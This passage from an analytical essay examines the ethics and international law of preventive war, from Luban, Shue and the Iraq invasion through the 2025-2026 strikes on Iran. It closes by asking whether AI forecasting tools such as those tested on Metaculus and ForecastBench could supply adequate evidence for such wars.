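- *It turns rivals into threats.* Each state knows that the other may attack on the basis of a calculation it cannot see or predict.

Luban concedes that necessity and proportionality would still forbid many of these wars. But the governments applying those conditions would be the same ones that feared an attack.

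Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains how rivals become threats to each other. If states rarely strike first, state A can expect state B to wait, so A can safely wait too, and B knows this. If both may strike early, B has to worry that A will. That gives B a reason to attack sooner, which gives A a reason to attack sooner still. Two governments that want only to be safe can start a war this way. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear rivalry and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

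Shue's argument needs only a general expectation that states will not attack first. A rule can support that expectation even if it has never stopped a government that was determined to fight. This answers a sceptic who could object that permission makes little difference because governments ignore the rules anyway. *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (2003), an essay in a Carnegie Council roundtable, takes roughly the sceptical view, and its author knows of no case in which international law blocked a decision for war. Law did not stop Britain in 2003, although the head of its armed forces asked for a clear legal answer first.

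### A permission for rogue states only

Luban would still allow some preventive wars. Their supporters often point out that Britain and France could have stopped Hitler more cheaply in the mid-1930s. Luban thinks the argument is sound, but only for governments like Hitler's. He would permit a preventive war on four conditions:

- The target is a rogue state. It is militaristic, has an ideology that favours violence and a record of acting on it, and is building the means to threaten others.
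- An attack is very likely. Luban offers 80 percent as an example of a threshold.
- The danger is an armed attack on people's basic rights, not a loss of wealth. Otherwise Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor, since the US Navy was able to cut off its imports.
- The state that goes to war is the one in danger, not a third party.

The threshold needs a safeguard, because small risks add up over time. A rival with a 10 percent chance of attacking each year has about an 80 percent chance of attacking within fifteen years. Luban refuses to call such an attack imminent, because a rival that unlikely to attack in any given year probably doesn't intend to attack at all. He wants evidence about the present government. Confirmed evidence that Saddam Hussein was seeking a nuclear weapon to give to terrorists would have been enough for him, but not a fear that Saddam's successors might someday do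 so.

In Luban's view, Iraq was plainly a rogue state, but it was likely to use any new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. Those countries might have had a right to fight a preventive war if Iraq had been rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain did not. Limiting this right to the likely targets has the practical advantage of leaving far fewer governments entitled to decide, though it seems harsh to forbid a strong country to help a weak one that cannot defend itself.

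### Who decides which state is a rogue?

Shue objects that under the American strategy of 2002, a rogue state was any government that the Bush administration called one at the time. He accepts that a threat of preventive attack does little extra harm if it is aimed only at "predatory" enemies, who will attack regardless. The threat cannot give them a new reason to strike, although it might make them desperate. The Taliban government in Afghanistan was predatory in this sense because it had already helped terrorists attack the United States. Shue knew of no evidence that Iraq, Iran or North Korea was committed to doing so.

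Any government wrongly put on such a list gains a reason to attack first, so adding a few doubtful names as a precaution can make the country that draws up the list less safe. Shue was especially critical of John Bolton, a senior State Department official. After the invasion, Bolton played down the question of whether Iraq had possessed weapons and mentioned that Saddam had kept "a coterie" of scientists. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

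Shue describes Luban's article as largely a defence of the administration's policy. That is unfair, because Luban's last condition rules out the Iraq war. But the objection about labels applies to Luban too, since each threatened government would decide whether its enemy fitted his description. Luban's own example shows how hard that judgment can be. He quotes Winston Churchill, who wrote in 1937 that Hitler might yet prove one of the great figures who enrich history. By then Hitler had been in power for four years and had sent troops into the Rhineland.

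Dipert disagrees with Shue about how openly a state should describe its policy. Shue wants it to name its targets precisely, so that nobody else feels threatened. Dipert would leave the conditions for an attack unspecified, because an enemy who knew them could arm up to the limit or hide just the weapons that would provoke one. Shue is right about enemies that can be deterred, and Dipert about those that cannot. Dipert says a promise never to strike first would be the better policy if every dangerous state could be deterred, but he would keep the threat because he thinks some states and terrorist groups cannot be. However, a vague threat also frightens the states that can be deterred, and there are many more of them.

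### Dipert's simulations

Dipert also challenges the assumption that permission must lead to more war. He ran computer simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does. In each run, two players faced this choice 500 to 1,000 times in a row. Dipert averaged the results of up to ten runs and recorded which player did better and how much destruction the two suffered in total.

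The ordinary players used tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. Dipert made them a little erratic, so depending on the version, they attacked without provocation 1 to 15 percent of the time and sometimes declared a ceasefire on their own. Preventive players behaved the same way, except that if the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, they struck first in 10 to 90 percent of cases. They also made some preventive attacks, from 1 to 20 percent, on opponents who were not going to attack.

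The preventive players often did better than the others, and in some versions total destruction was lower too. But when mistaken attacks rose much above 10 percent of cases, total destruction increased, even if one player still came out ahead. Dipert therefore suggests that a state's evidence should be about 90 percent accurate. He admits that this threshold depended heavily on the values he chose, and that the simulations don't prove such a policy would work in the real world.

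The simulations show that in some possible worlds, allowing preventive attacks does not cause more destruction, but they are much weaker evidence about the real world. A preventive player learns what its opponent will do next, subject to an error rate that Dipert chose, while much of the dispute is about whether real governments can make such forecasts at all. Dipert also set the rates of unprovoked attacks and false alarms in advance. Luban and Shue expect those rates to rise once rivals know that they may strike each other early, so the simulations leave out the effect that worries them most. There are only two players, so nobody else can follow a bad example. The same two players also return for every round, whereas Saddam's government did not survive the invasion.

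The 10 percent limit is also harder to meet than it sounds, if it means no more than one preventive attack in ten may be a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, of whom 2 percent were real threats, A would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20 percent to about 0.2 percent.

### Ten judges and one harmless state

The risk of a mistaken war also grows with the number of states that may decide alone. Suppose ten states could each attack a harmless country, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one attacks.

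The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the member most inclined to act effectively makes the decision, and that member may have made the largest mistake. Good intentions don't remove the problem. In the example, all ten states are trying to get the answer right.

If at least three of the ten states had to see a threat before any could attack, the chance of a wrongful attack would fall from 40 percent to about 1 percent. The states would still recognize most real threats. If each had a 60 percent chance of recognizing one, at least three would do so in about 99 cases out of 100.

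These figures assume that the states make their mistakes independently. If all ten believed the same lying informant, they would all make the same mistake, so having ten judges would be no more dangerous than having one, and requiring three to agree would be no safer. Iraq was somewhere in between, since allied intelligence services shared reports but their governments still disagreed about the war. Few countries could have invaded Iraq, so ten is too many judges for a war like that one, though it is less unrealistic for an air raid on a neighbour's reactor.

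### Making states answer for their forecasts

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, tried to design a procedure that would permit some preventive wars without letting each state judge its own case. Allen Buchanan is a philosopher and Robert Keohane a political scientist. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use force against a distant danger would have to go through four steps:

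1. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council before it acts.
2. It makes a contract with a diverse group of other states and agrees in advance to an outside review.
3. After the attack, an impartial body examines whether what each side said beforehand was accurate, and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, the attacker pays a penalty or the states that opposed the attack do.

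The existing rules are much weaker. A state that claims self-defence under Article 51 reports on its own conduct, and the article attaches no consequences to an unfavourable report. Buchanan and Keohane also tried to make the penalties enforceable. A powerful state could put money into a special account beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay. The Council could treat votes on the review as procedural so that no permanent member could veto them. A state occupying its target would lose much of its power to make decisions there if the reviewers found against it.

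If the Council refused permission, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own review procedures. This would help when a permanent member cast a veto for selfish reasons, but it would also give a mistaken government a second chance to win approval. If each body had an independent 5 percent chance of approving an unnecessary war, the chance that at least one would approve it would be nearly 10 percent.

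### Lee's objections and Doyle's standards

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, the philosopher Steven Lee (2005) argues that the proposal overlooks the people who would be attacked. He says that anyone defending preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. A careful procedure may make the forecast more reliable, but McMahan's example of the dangerous boy suggests that even a reliable forecast doesn't make anyone liable.

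Lee also doubts that such procedures can control the wider effects of preventive war, and describes three in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*. One preventive war sets a precedent that makes the next one politically easier. It also gives aggressors a pretext, and it weakens deterrence because states can no longer trust that restraint will keep them safe. A ban on using force first works partly because everyone can see when a state has broken it. A rule that allows preventive force when a panel finds the danger serious enough still depends on a disputed judgement, which bias can affect.

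In their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane called Lee's critique "probing and fair minded" but still held that the right institutional process could justify preventive force. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, quotes them as saying that their procedures would help keep even the overthrow of a government proportionate. This answer concerns the consequences of using force, not whether the people attacked are liable to it. Buchanan came closer to answering Lee in 2007, when he argued that some targets are already wrongfully imposing a terrible risk on others. This argument could justify attacking leaders who are planning an atrocity, but it does much less to justify killing their conscripts.

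Michael Doyle, the political scientist on whose lectures McMahan commented, proposed that the Council and individual states should weigh four standards:

- *Lethality* is the amount of harm that the attack would do.
- *Likelihood* depends on the target's threats, past aggression, power, ideology and type of government.
- *Legitimacy* covers traditional just war conditions such as proportionality.
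- *Legality* covers both the target's past violations of law and the intervening state's efforts to act lawfully.

Banta explains that Doyle meant these standards to be multiplied, so a high score on one can partly make up for a low score on another. A clear benefit of multiplying is that a threat with no likelihood scores zero, however deadly it would be. But the scores are a matter of judgement, and some facts may count twice. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, for example, was both past aggression and a violation of law. Doyle also treats liberal governments as less of a threat to one another, which critics see as giving some states special rights over others.

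Luban and Shue later expressed some sympathy for Buchanan and Keohane's approach. Shue thought that holding states accountable could help break the circle of mutual fear. Luban liked the emphasis on international institutions but pointed out that the necessary ones do not exist. Other critics doubt that powerful states would obey a reviewing body unless it had nearly the authority of a world government.

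### Would Iraq have passed?

Buchanan, Keohane and Doyle all held that the actual Iraq war did not qualify under their schemes. According to Banta, they cited weak evidence, suspicion about American interests in Iraq, and the lack of any procedure for holding the United States responsible afterwards.

The United States carried out part of the first step when Colin Powell presented evidence to the Security Council in February 2003. Most members were not persuaded, and within weeks UN inspectors had rejected the main nuclear claims. So the case for invading Iraq would probably have failed at that step. A coalition of democracies might have decided differently, since democratic governments were divided over the war. The result would have depended on which countries belonged and how many votes the coalition required.

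It is less clear that the threat of penalties would have stopped the Bush administration. Penalties deter a government that knows it is exaggerating, but one that sincerely expects to find weapons also expects the reviewers to vindicate it. The threat might still have given officials a reason to check their sources, for example by asking whether any American had properly questioned Curveball.

Banta goes further and imagines that Iraq really had banned weapons and ties to terrorists, that many democracies approved the invasion, and that Washington accepted an impartial review. He concludes that the war would still have been disproportionate because of the chaos that followed it. By one rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which meant some 500,000 for Iraq. The United States never had even 200,000 there. If it had announced a force of half a million,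 Iraqis might well have expected a war of conquest. The proposed procedures also would not have prevented Washington from disbanding the Iraqi army, which put about 400,000 men out of work.

This is a serious objection, since the reviewers would ask about proportionality only after the damage was done. But Banta probably makes the failure look too certain. Other states could have refused to sign the contract until there was a credible plan for the occupation. He also thinks that even if terrorists had eventually used Iraqi weapons against the United States, that attack and the defensive war after it would probably have killed fewer people than the invasion did. That may be true of a chemical attack, but it is much less certain for a nuclear weapon in a large city.

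### How can anyone judge a strike that worked?

Iraq would have been an easy case for reviewers, because the invaders controlled the country and could search for the weapons. A successful strike on a real danger would be much harder to assess. Luban thinks that once a preventive war has begun, nobody can ever find out whether the forecast behind it was right.

If state A bombs state B's half-built weapons plant and B never attacks, reviewers might still establish what the plant was for, how many people the raid killed, and whether A described its evidence honestly. If B's leaders had already drawn up plans to use the weapon, documents might prove it. But if they had not yet decided whether to use it, there was no decision for reviewers to find.

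If no attack follows the raid, that is slight evidence that the threat was not real. Suppose the reviewers had thought there was a 30 percent chance that B would attack if A did nothing, and that the raid would stop four out of five such attacks. When no attack comes, they should lower their estimate that the threat was real from 30 percent to about 26 percent, because the absence of an attack was certain if the threat was false but only 80 percent likely if it was real.

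Reviewers could learn more from the threats that a state reported but did not act on. If a government had told the Council of twenty threats, giving each an 80 percent chance of leading to an attack within five years, about sixteen attacks should have followed. If only two did, the Council would have good reason to distrust its next warning. But governments would have to record their forecasts in advance, and few would want to publish secret intelligence or admit how often they had been wrong. A state might also act on the threats it was surest about, leaving the Council to judge it on the rest.

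Penalties would therefore be fairer if they depended on whether the attacking government was honest and careful rather than on whether its forecast came true. Even then, reviewers would need access to the target's scientists and records, which a government that has just been bombed is unlikely to provide. Reviewers would have the best access after an invasion that overthrew that government, so a state anxious to prove itself right would have a reason to invade rather than choose a less destructive attack.

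## Did the Iraq war become a precedent?

The Iraq war did not change the law on preventive force. The governments that fought it did not rely on a legal right to attack distant threats, and most other governments opposed the war. But a war can also be a political precedent, as an example that later leaders copy or a warning that makes them hold back. Iraq was mainly a warning for about twenty years, but it did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

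### How conduct becomes law

The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the usual method for finding customary rules. A rule exists only if there is a general practice that states accept as law. A state's silence can count as acceptance, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Suppose State A bombs State B's half-built weapons plant. If A tells the Security Council that any state may now destroy distant threats, and most governments agree, the raid is evidence of a new rule. If A says instead that B attacked it last month, the raid supports the existing rule, even if A is lying.

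In Nicaragua's case against the United States for mining its harbours and supporting rebels, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule. If a state claims a new right, the claim may help to change the law, but only if other states share it. American officials had also complained about Nicaragua's ideology and armaments, but the judges treated those complaints as statements of policy because the United States had not offered them as legal grounds.

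States have often used force despite the ban on it. A 2005 essay in The American Interest cites a count of at least 200 uses of force before the end of the Cold War that had neither the Council's explicit authorization nor a plausible claim of self-defence. The judges held that the rule can stand without perfect compliance, provided that states generally treat violations as breaches of it. That is reasonable, since a high burglary rate doesn't make burglary legal, but it means that the rule depends on other governments continuing to object.

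### What states claimed and accepted, 2003 to 2005

The American ambassador told the Security Council in a *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003) that Iraq's "continued material breaches" of its disarmament obligations made the invasion necessary and that existing resolutions authorized it. He also mentioned defending the United States from the threat posed by Iraq, but he did not invoke Article 51. Britain complained in its letter of Iraq's long failure to cooperate with inspectors, and Australia said the objective was to make Iraq comply with its disarmament obligations.

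Bush put more weight on the threat the next day. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Commencement of Military Operations* (2003), he said that peaceful means would neither protect the United States from Iraq nor enforce the resolutions. By the standard of the 1986 judgment, that was mostly a statement of policy. Legally, the war could at most be a precedent for reviving an old authorization after a state breaks a ceasefire, and very few states are subject to such an authorization.

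Other governments did not accept even the narrower claim. According to the Acronym Institute, a clear majority of UN members opposed starting the war without the Council's backing. In May 2003 the Council recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers and gave them duties, but it did not endorse the invasion. Some supporters of the war took the recognition as approval after the fact, though even opponents of the invasion had good reason to want someone to govern Iraq.

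Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2003 that the new American policy fundamentally challenged the principles behind world peace. A year later he called the war illegal. The 2004 High-level Panel, which he had appointed, also rejected a right to act alone against distant threats. At the 2005 World Summit, governments declared the UN Charter's existing provisions sufficient for the full range of threats.

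According to the essay in The American Interest, the panel left two problems unsolved. The first is that weapons a state can use without warning blur the difference between imminent and latent threats, as the Bush administration had argued. The second is that the Security Council often fails to act, as it did during the genocide in Rwanda. These problems are good reasons to look for better rules, but they don't show that states had agreed on any.

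### The last war of its kind?

An article in The American Interest argued that the invasion of Iraq "may well have been the last" war of its kind. No weapons had been found and the occupation had failed, so the article expected it to be almost impossible to win American or international agreement to another. It expressed regret that these failures might also discredit smaller uses of preventive force, and it argued for preserving those under agreed international standards.

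The Bush administration kept the doctrine in its National Security Strategy of March 2006, which said that the place of preemption "remains the same" and named Iran as possibly the greatest challenge from any single country. But in practice the administration had become more cautious. In 2007 Israel asked Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was secretly building. He refused because American intelligence agencies, though confident that it was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. That December the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. Bush later wrote that he could hardly have explained an attack on Iran after that.

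Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, and hardly any government protested. Their silence is weak evidence that they accepted a new rule allowing preventive force. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject.

The Iraq war also influenced the House of Commons in 2013, when it voted 285 to 272 against joining strikes on Syria for using chemical weapons. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The strikes would have responded to an attack that had already happened, so the memory of Iraq made even some uses of force that weren't preventive harder to defend.

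Barack Obama's administration left the language of preemption out of its 2010 strategy, but it broadened what counted as an imminent threat when it attacked terrorists. In a paper that became public in 2013, its Justice Department argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The Iraq war thus discouraged invasions more than drone strikes, which were cheaper and could kill a suspect without committing an army.

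### Russia's language in 2022

When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he called NATO's expansion a matter of life and death for Russia and said Ukraine wanted nuclear weapons. In May he described the invasion as a preemptive response to aggression. Ukraine was not about to attack Russia, so the dangers he described could at most have supported a claim of preventive war.

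For his legal claim, he instead invoked Article 51 and a request for help from Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions of Ukraine that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. Like the American government in 2003, he used a distant threat to persuade the public and a more conventional argument as his legal basis. The General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to deplore the invasion as aggression, which is strong evidence that states had not accepted a right to fight such wars.

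Putin mentioned Iraq in the same speech, but as an example of an illegal war that Washington had defended with false claims about weapons. He probably did not need Iraq as a model, since Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014. Iraq was more useful to him for accusing his critics of hypocrisy.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and might build one within a year, or even a few months. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by its government's count, and about 30 in Israel.

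Iran did have enriched uranium, and inspectors had measured it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) puts the stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent before the strikes. A bomb needs about 90 percent, and a 2015 agreement, now defunct, had limited Iran to 3.67 percent. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of the 60 percent material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. The day before Israel attacked, the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors.

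There was much less evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that it was not building one, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. President Donald Trump dismissed the American assessment. When reporters compared the case with Iraq, he said that Iraq had never had such weapons, whereas Iran had gathered a great deal of material. His comparison was fair about the uranium, but he did not address Iran's intentions.

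Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential and imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The United States told the Council it was exercising collective self-defence, which means helping another state that is under attack. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice allowed this only if the other state has suffered an armed attack and has declared that it was attacked, so the American claim depended on Israel's.

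Most international lawyers thought Israel's claim failed because no Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) agrees that the 2025 strikes did not meet the requirement of imminence, but defends them as part of a war that had begun on 7 October 2023. Iran had supported the armed groups fighting Israel and had twice attacked Israel directly with large numbers of missiles.

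This is the best legal argument for the June strikes, because a state already under attack does not have to show that another attack is imminent. But the 1986 judgment makes it hard to prove. The judges ruled that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands to carry one out or is substantially involved in sending them, but not if it only supplies weapons or logistical support. Israel would have to show that Iran took a substantial part in the groups' attacks, and that destroying nuclear plants was a necessary response to those attacks.

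The leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and many Muslim-majority countries condemned the strikes. French President Emmanuel Macron said the American bombing had no legal basis, although he shared its aim.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American forces and allies across the region, including states that had taken no part in the attack. D’Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, reported in March that the retaliation had reached as far as Azerbaijan, Cyprus and Türkiye. By then nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, and the United States had lost at least thirteen service members.

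D'Alessandra sorts the American government's reasons into three groups: protecting Iranians from their government during mass protests, changing the regime, and self-defence. Of these, the Charter allows only self-defence without the Council's approval, and Just Security describes three versions of that claim:

- Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, treated 47 years of Iranian hostility and support for terrorism as a series of armed attacks.
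- Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first". The White House did not mention an imminent attack in its report to Congress on 2 March.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone. He later retreated from this.

Rubio's version would have been the most dangerous as a general rule, because any state could gain a right to strike just by learning that its ally was about to start a war.

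Most international lawyers again called the attack unlawful, because neither country was facing an actual or imminent armed attack. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, had thought that Israel's strikes in June 2025 might have been lawful anticipatory self-defence. Shortly before the second war, he and two colleagues wrote that there was no longer a similar justification.

Israel's defenders can make three main arguments:

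- *The earlier war had never ended.* Israel described its killing of Khamenei as part of an ongoing armed conflict. Iran was still supporting armed groups and carrying out cyberattacks. But the ceasefires of 2024 and 2025 had ended or sharply reduced the major fighting, even though all sides sometimes broke them.
- *This was the last window.* Netanyahu said that Iran was moving its nuclear and missile programmes to new sites that Israel could not bomb. That might show that Israel was losing its chance to act, but not that Iran was planning to attack.
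- *Iran threatened Israel's existence.* Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and had spent heavily on missiles and armed groups. But the strikes of 2025 had set back the nuclear programme, so a nuclear attack was further off than before.

The writers in Just Security sympathize with Israel's position but find the new war harder to justify than the old one. They doubt that the threat of retaliation would reliably deter Iran's leaders, because of their religious ideology. Iran's behaviour gives some reason to think otherwise. In June 2025 it warned Qatar before firing missiles at an American base there, which suggests that it wanted to limit the fighting. It was far less restrained in 2026, after its enemies had killed its leader and talked of regime change. Record had feared that Saddam Hussein would also abandon restraint if he knew he was doomed.

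### Did other governments accept a new rule?

Many Western governments supported the 2026 operation or responded mildly. Canada and Australia backed it within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported its aims but did not judge its legality. Spain and later Italy said it was illegal, and France also criticized the operation. Russia and China condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

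This support is poor evidence of a new legal right. Belgium's foreign minister called the operation justified for global security but admitted it did not comply with the law. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said classifying the events legally would have "relatively little effect". Neither argued that states may lawfully attack distant threats. The attackers did not clearly claim such a right either, since they cited ongoing attacks and imminent danger.

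But Merz's remark points to a different risk, that the ban on force will weaken if governments stop objecting when a state breaks it. Just Security compares the reaction to the view that NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo was "illegal but legitimate". Sympathy for Iranians, whose government had killed thousands of protesters in January, probably contributed to the reaction. A government weakens the ban more by saying legality doesn't matter than by calling a war illegal but excusable, because it no longer upholds the rule and the next attacker has less to explain.

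The article also discusses a right of self-preservation, under which the law could not forbid a state to protect its own existence. States made similar claims before the UN Charter, as Britain did when it bombarded Copenhagen in 1807. A state facing destruction will probably ignore the law anyway. But a general right of self-preservation would be very easy to abuse. Putin, for example, described his war in Ukraine as a matter of life and death.

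### Where matters stand in December 2026

A ceasefire in April ended the most intense fighting. The two sides later attacked each other again, then agreed in June to stop, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. They also signed a memorandum of understanding that month, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which once carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States is blockading Iran's ports, and Iran refuses to reopen the strait until the blockade ends. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, CBS News reported in *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

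Trump has long said that the war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. In 2025 he claimed that the first strikes had "obliterated" its programme. Either that was true, and there was much less reason to attack again eight months later, or the first strikes had not solved the problem that the second were meant to solve.

The bombing of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. But inspectors, who had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, no longer know where the enriched uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts the missing uranium at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent and about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it.

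Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but Iran has kept them out of its other facilities. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran answers that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. Its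 deputy foreign minister told Iranian television that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently.

Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. That is reassuring about those facilities, but not about places that inspectors have never entered. Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens* reports that Trump has named Pickaxe Mountain as a possible target if he resumes the strikes. Israel's defence minister has accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without saying where the work is happening or how far it has gone. After Iraq, other governments have good reason to ask for those details before they believe him.

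### Iraq and Iran compared

| | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of weapons | Gaps in old records, misread purchases and a fabricator's reports | Uranium that inspectors had measured, but no known decision to build a bomb |
| Evidence of a planned attack | None against the United States | Long-standing threats against Israel and missile attacks in 2024, but no known plan for a nuclear attack |
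| Alternatives | Inspectors were at work and wanted more months | In June 2025, inspections and talks were under way. By February 2026, Iran was keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. |
| Authorization | A disputed reading of old Council resolutions, and a vote in Congress | No Council resolution authorizing force, and no vote in Congress |
| Aims | Disarmament, pursued by overthrowing the government | Destroying nuclear and missile programmes, with regime change added in 2026 |

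The evidence of a dangerous capability was much stronger against Iran than it had been against Iraq. Israel also had a better claim to be the likely victim than the United States had in 2003, which matters if, as Luban argues, only the threatened state may act. Iran's threats and its attacks on Israel come closer to Walzer's "manifest intent to injure" than anything Saddam had recently done to the United States.

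The case for refusing to wait was weaker. Inspectors were due at Isfahan the day Israel attacked in June 2025, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later. Even if the talks had failed and Iran had misled the inspectors, Israel could still have attacked a few weeks later, and it would have known more. By February 2026 Iran was hiding more, so waiting would have revealed less, but its main enrichment plants were in ruins.

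The legal authority for the 2026 war was also weaker. In 2003 the United States could at least base its argument on resolutions about Iraq, and Congress had voted to authorize force. Trump began the 2026 war without a vote in Congress, where attempts to curb it narrowly failed. This helps explain why the 2005 prediction held for so long and then failed. The writers in The American Interest were probably right that nobody could build a consensus for another such war, but Trump was willing to act without one.

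After the invasion, American teams could search Iraq to check their government's claims. But in Iran the government is still in power and inspectors are shut out, so the United States and Israel know less about the uranium than they did before they attacked.

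## Would better prediction by AI answer the evidential objection?

Better prediction by AI could have prevented some of American agencies' mistakes about Iraq, but it does not yet give states good enough evidence for most preventive wars. AI systems now forecast world events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. Nobody has shown that they can predict a hostile government's decisions years ahead, and this would be hard to show because such threats are so rare.

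In 2006, before today's AI systems existed, Dipert argued that more preventive wars would meet his standard of evidence as states got better at collecting information through radar, infrared cameras, motion detectors and intercepted messages. He also imagined a state that knew, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another country was preparing to attack in two years. He thought the state would probably have a duty to strike now if doing so would save many lives and nothing else would stop the attack.

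Dipert's sensors collect facts about the present. An AI forecaster estimates the future from the facts it has, so it could help predict what the enemy will decide to do, a problem that sensors leave unsolved.

### How well does AI forecast world events?

Most AI forecasters rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They search the news, look up how often similar events have happened, and often combine several models' estimates into one probability.

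Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasters with ten professional human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, far too small to show that the professionals were still better. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI.

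In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. The questions included the price of oil, new restrictions on data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over several years.

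Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Its questions concern events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from databases, including one on armed conflict, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) claimed that their system equalled superforecasters, but they relied mainly on questions whose answers were already known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench's live questions.

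Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects this conclusion. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Those superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams.

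ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current price on its market questions, and an older model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the prices, though the best AI and the superforecasters came close. A government deciding whether to bomb a secret weapons plant will seldom have a good market price to rely on.

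State A's government would also be asking harder questions, such as whether State B will attack within five years and whether bombing B's plant would make an attack less likely. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, told Hindustan Times that he still expects human judgement to be better for forecasts several years ahead, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Skill does lengthen the period over which forecasts are useful. A 2015 study found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, though 300 days is still much less than five years.

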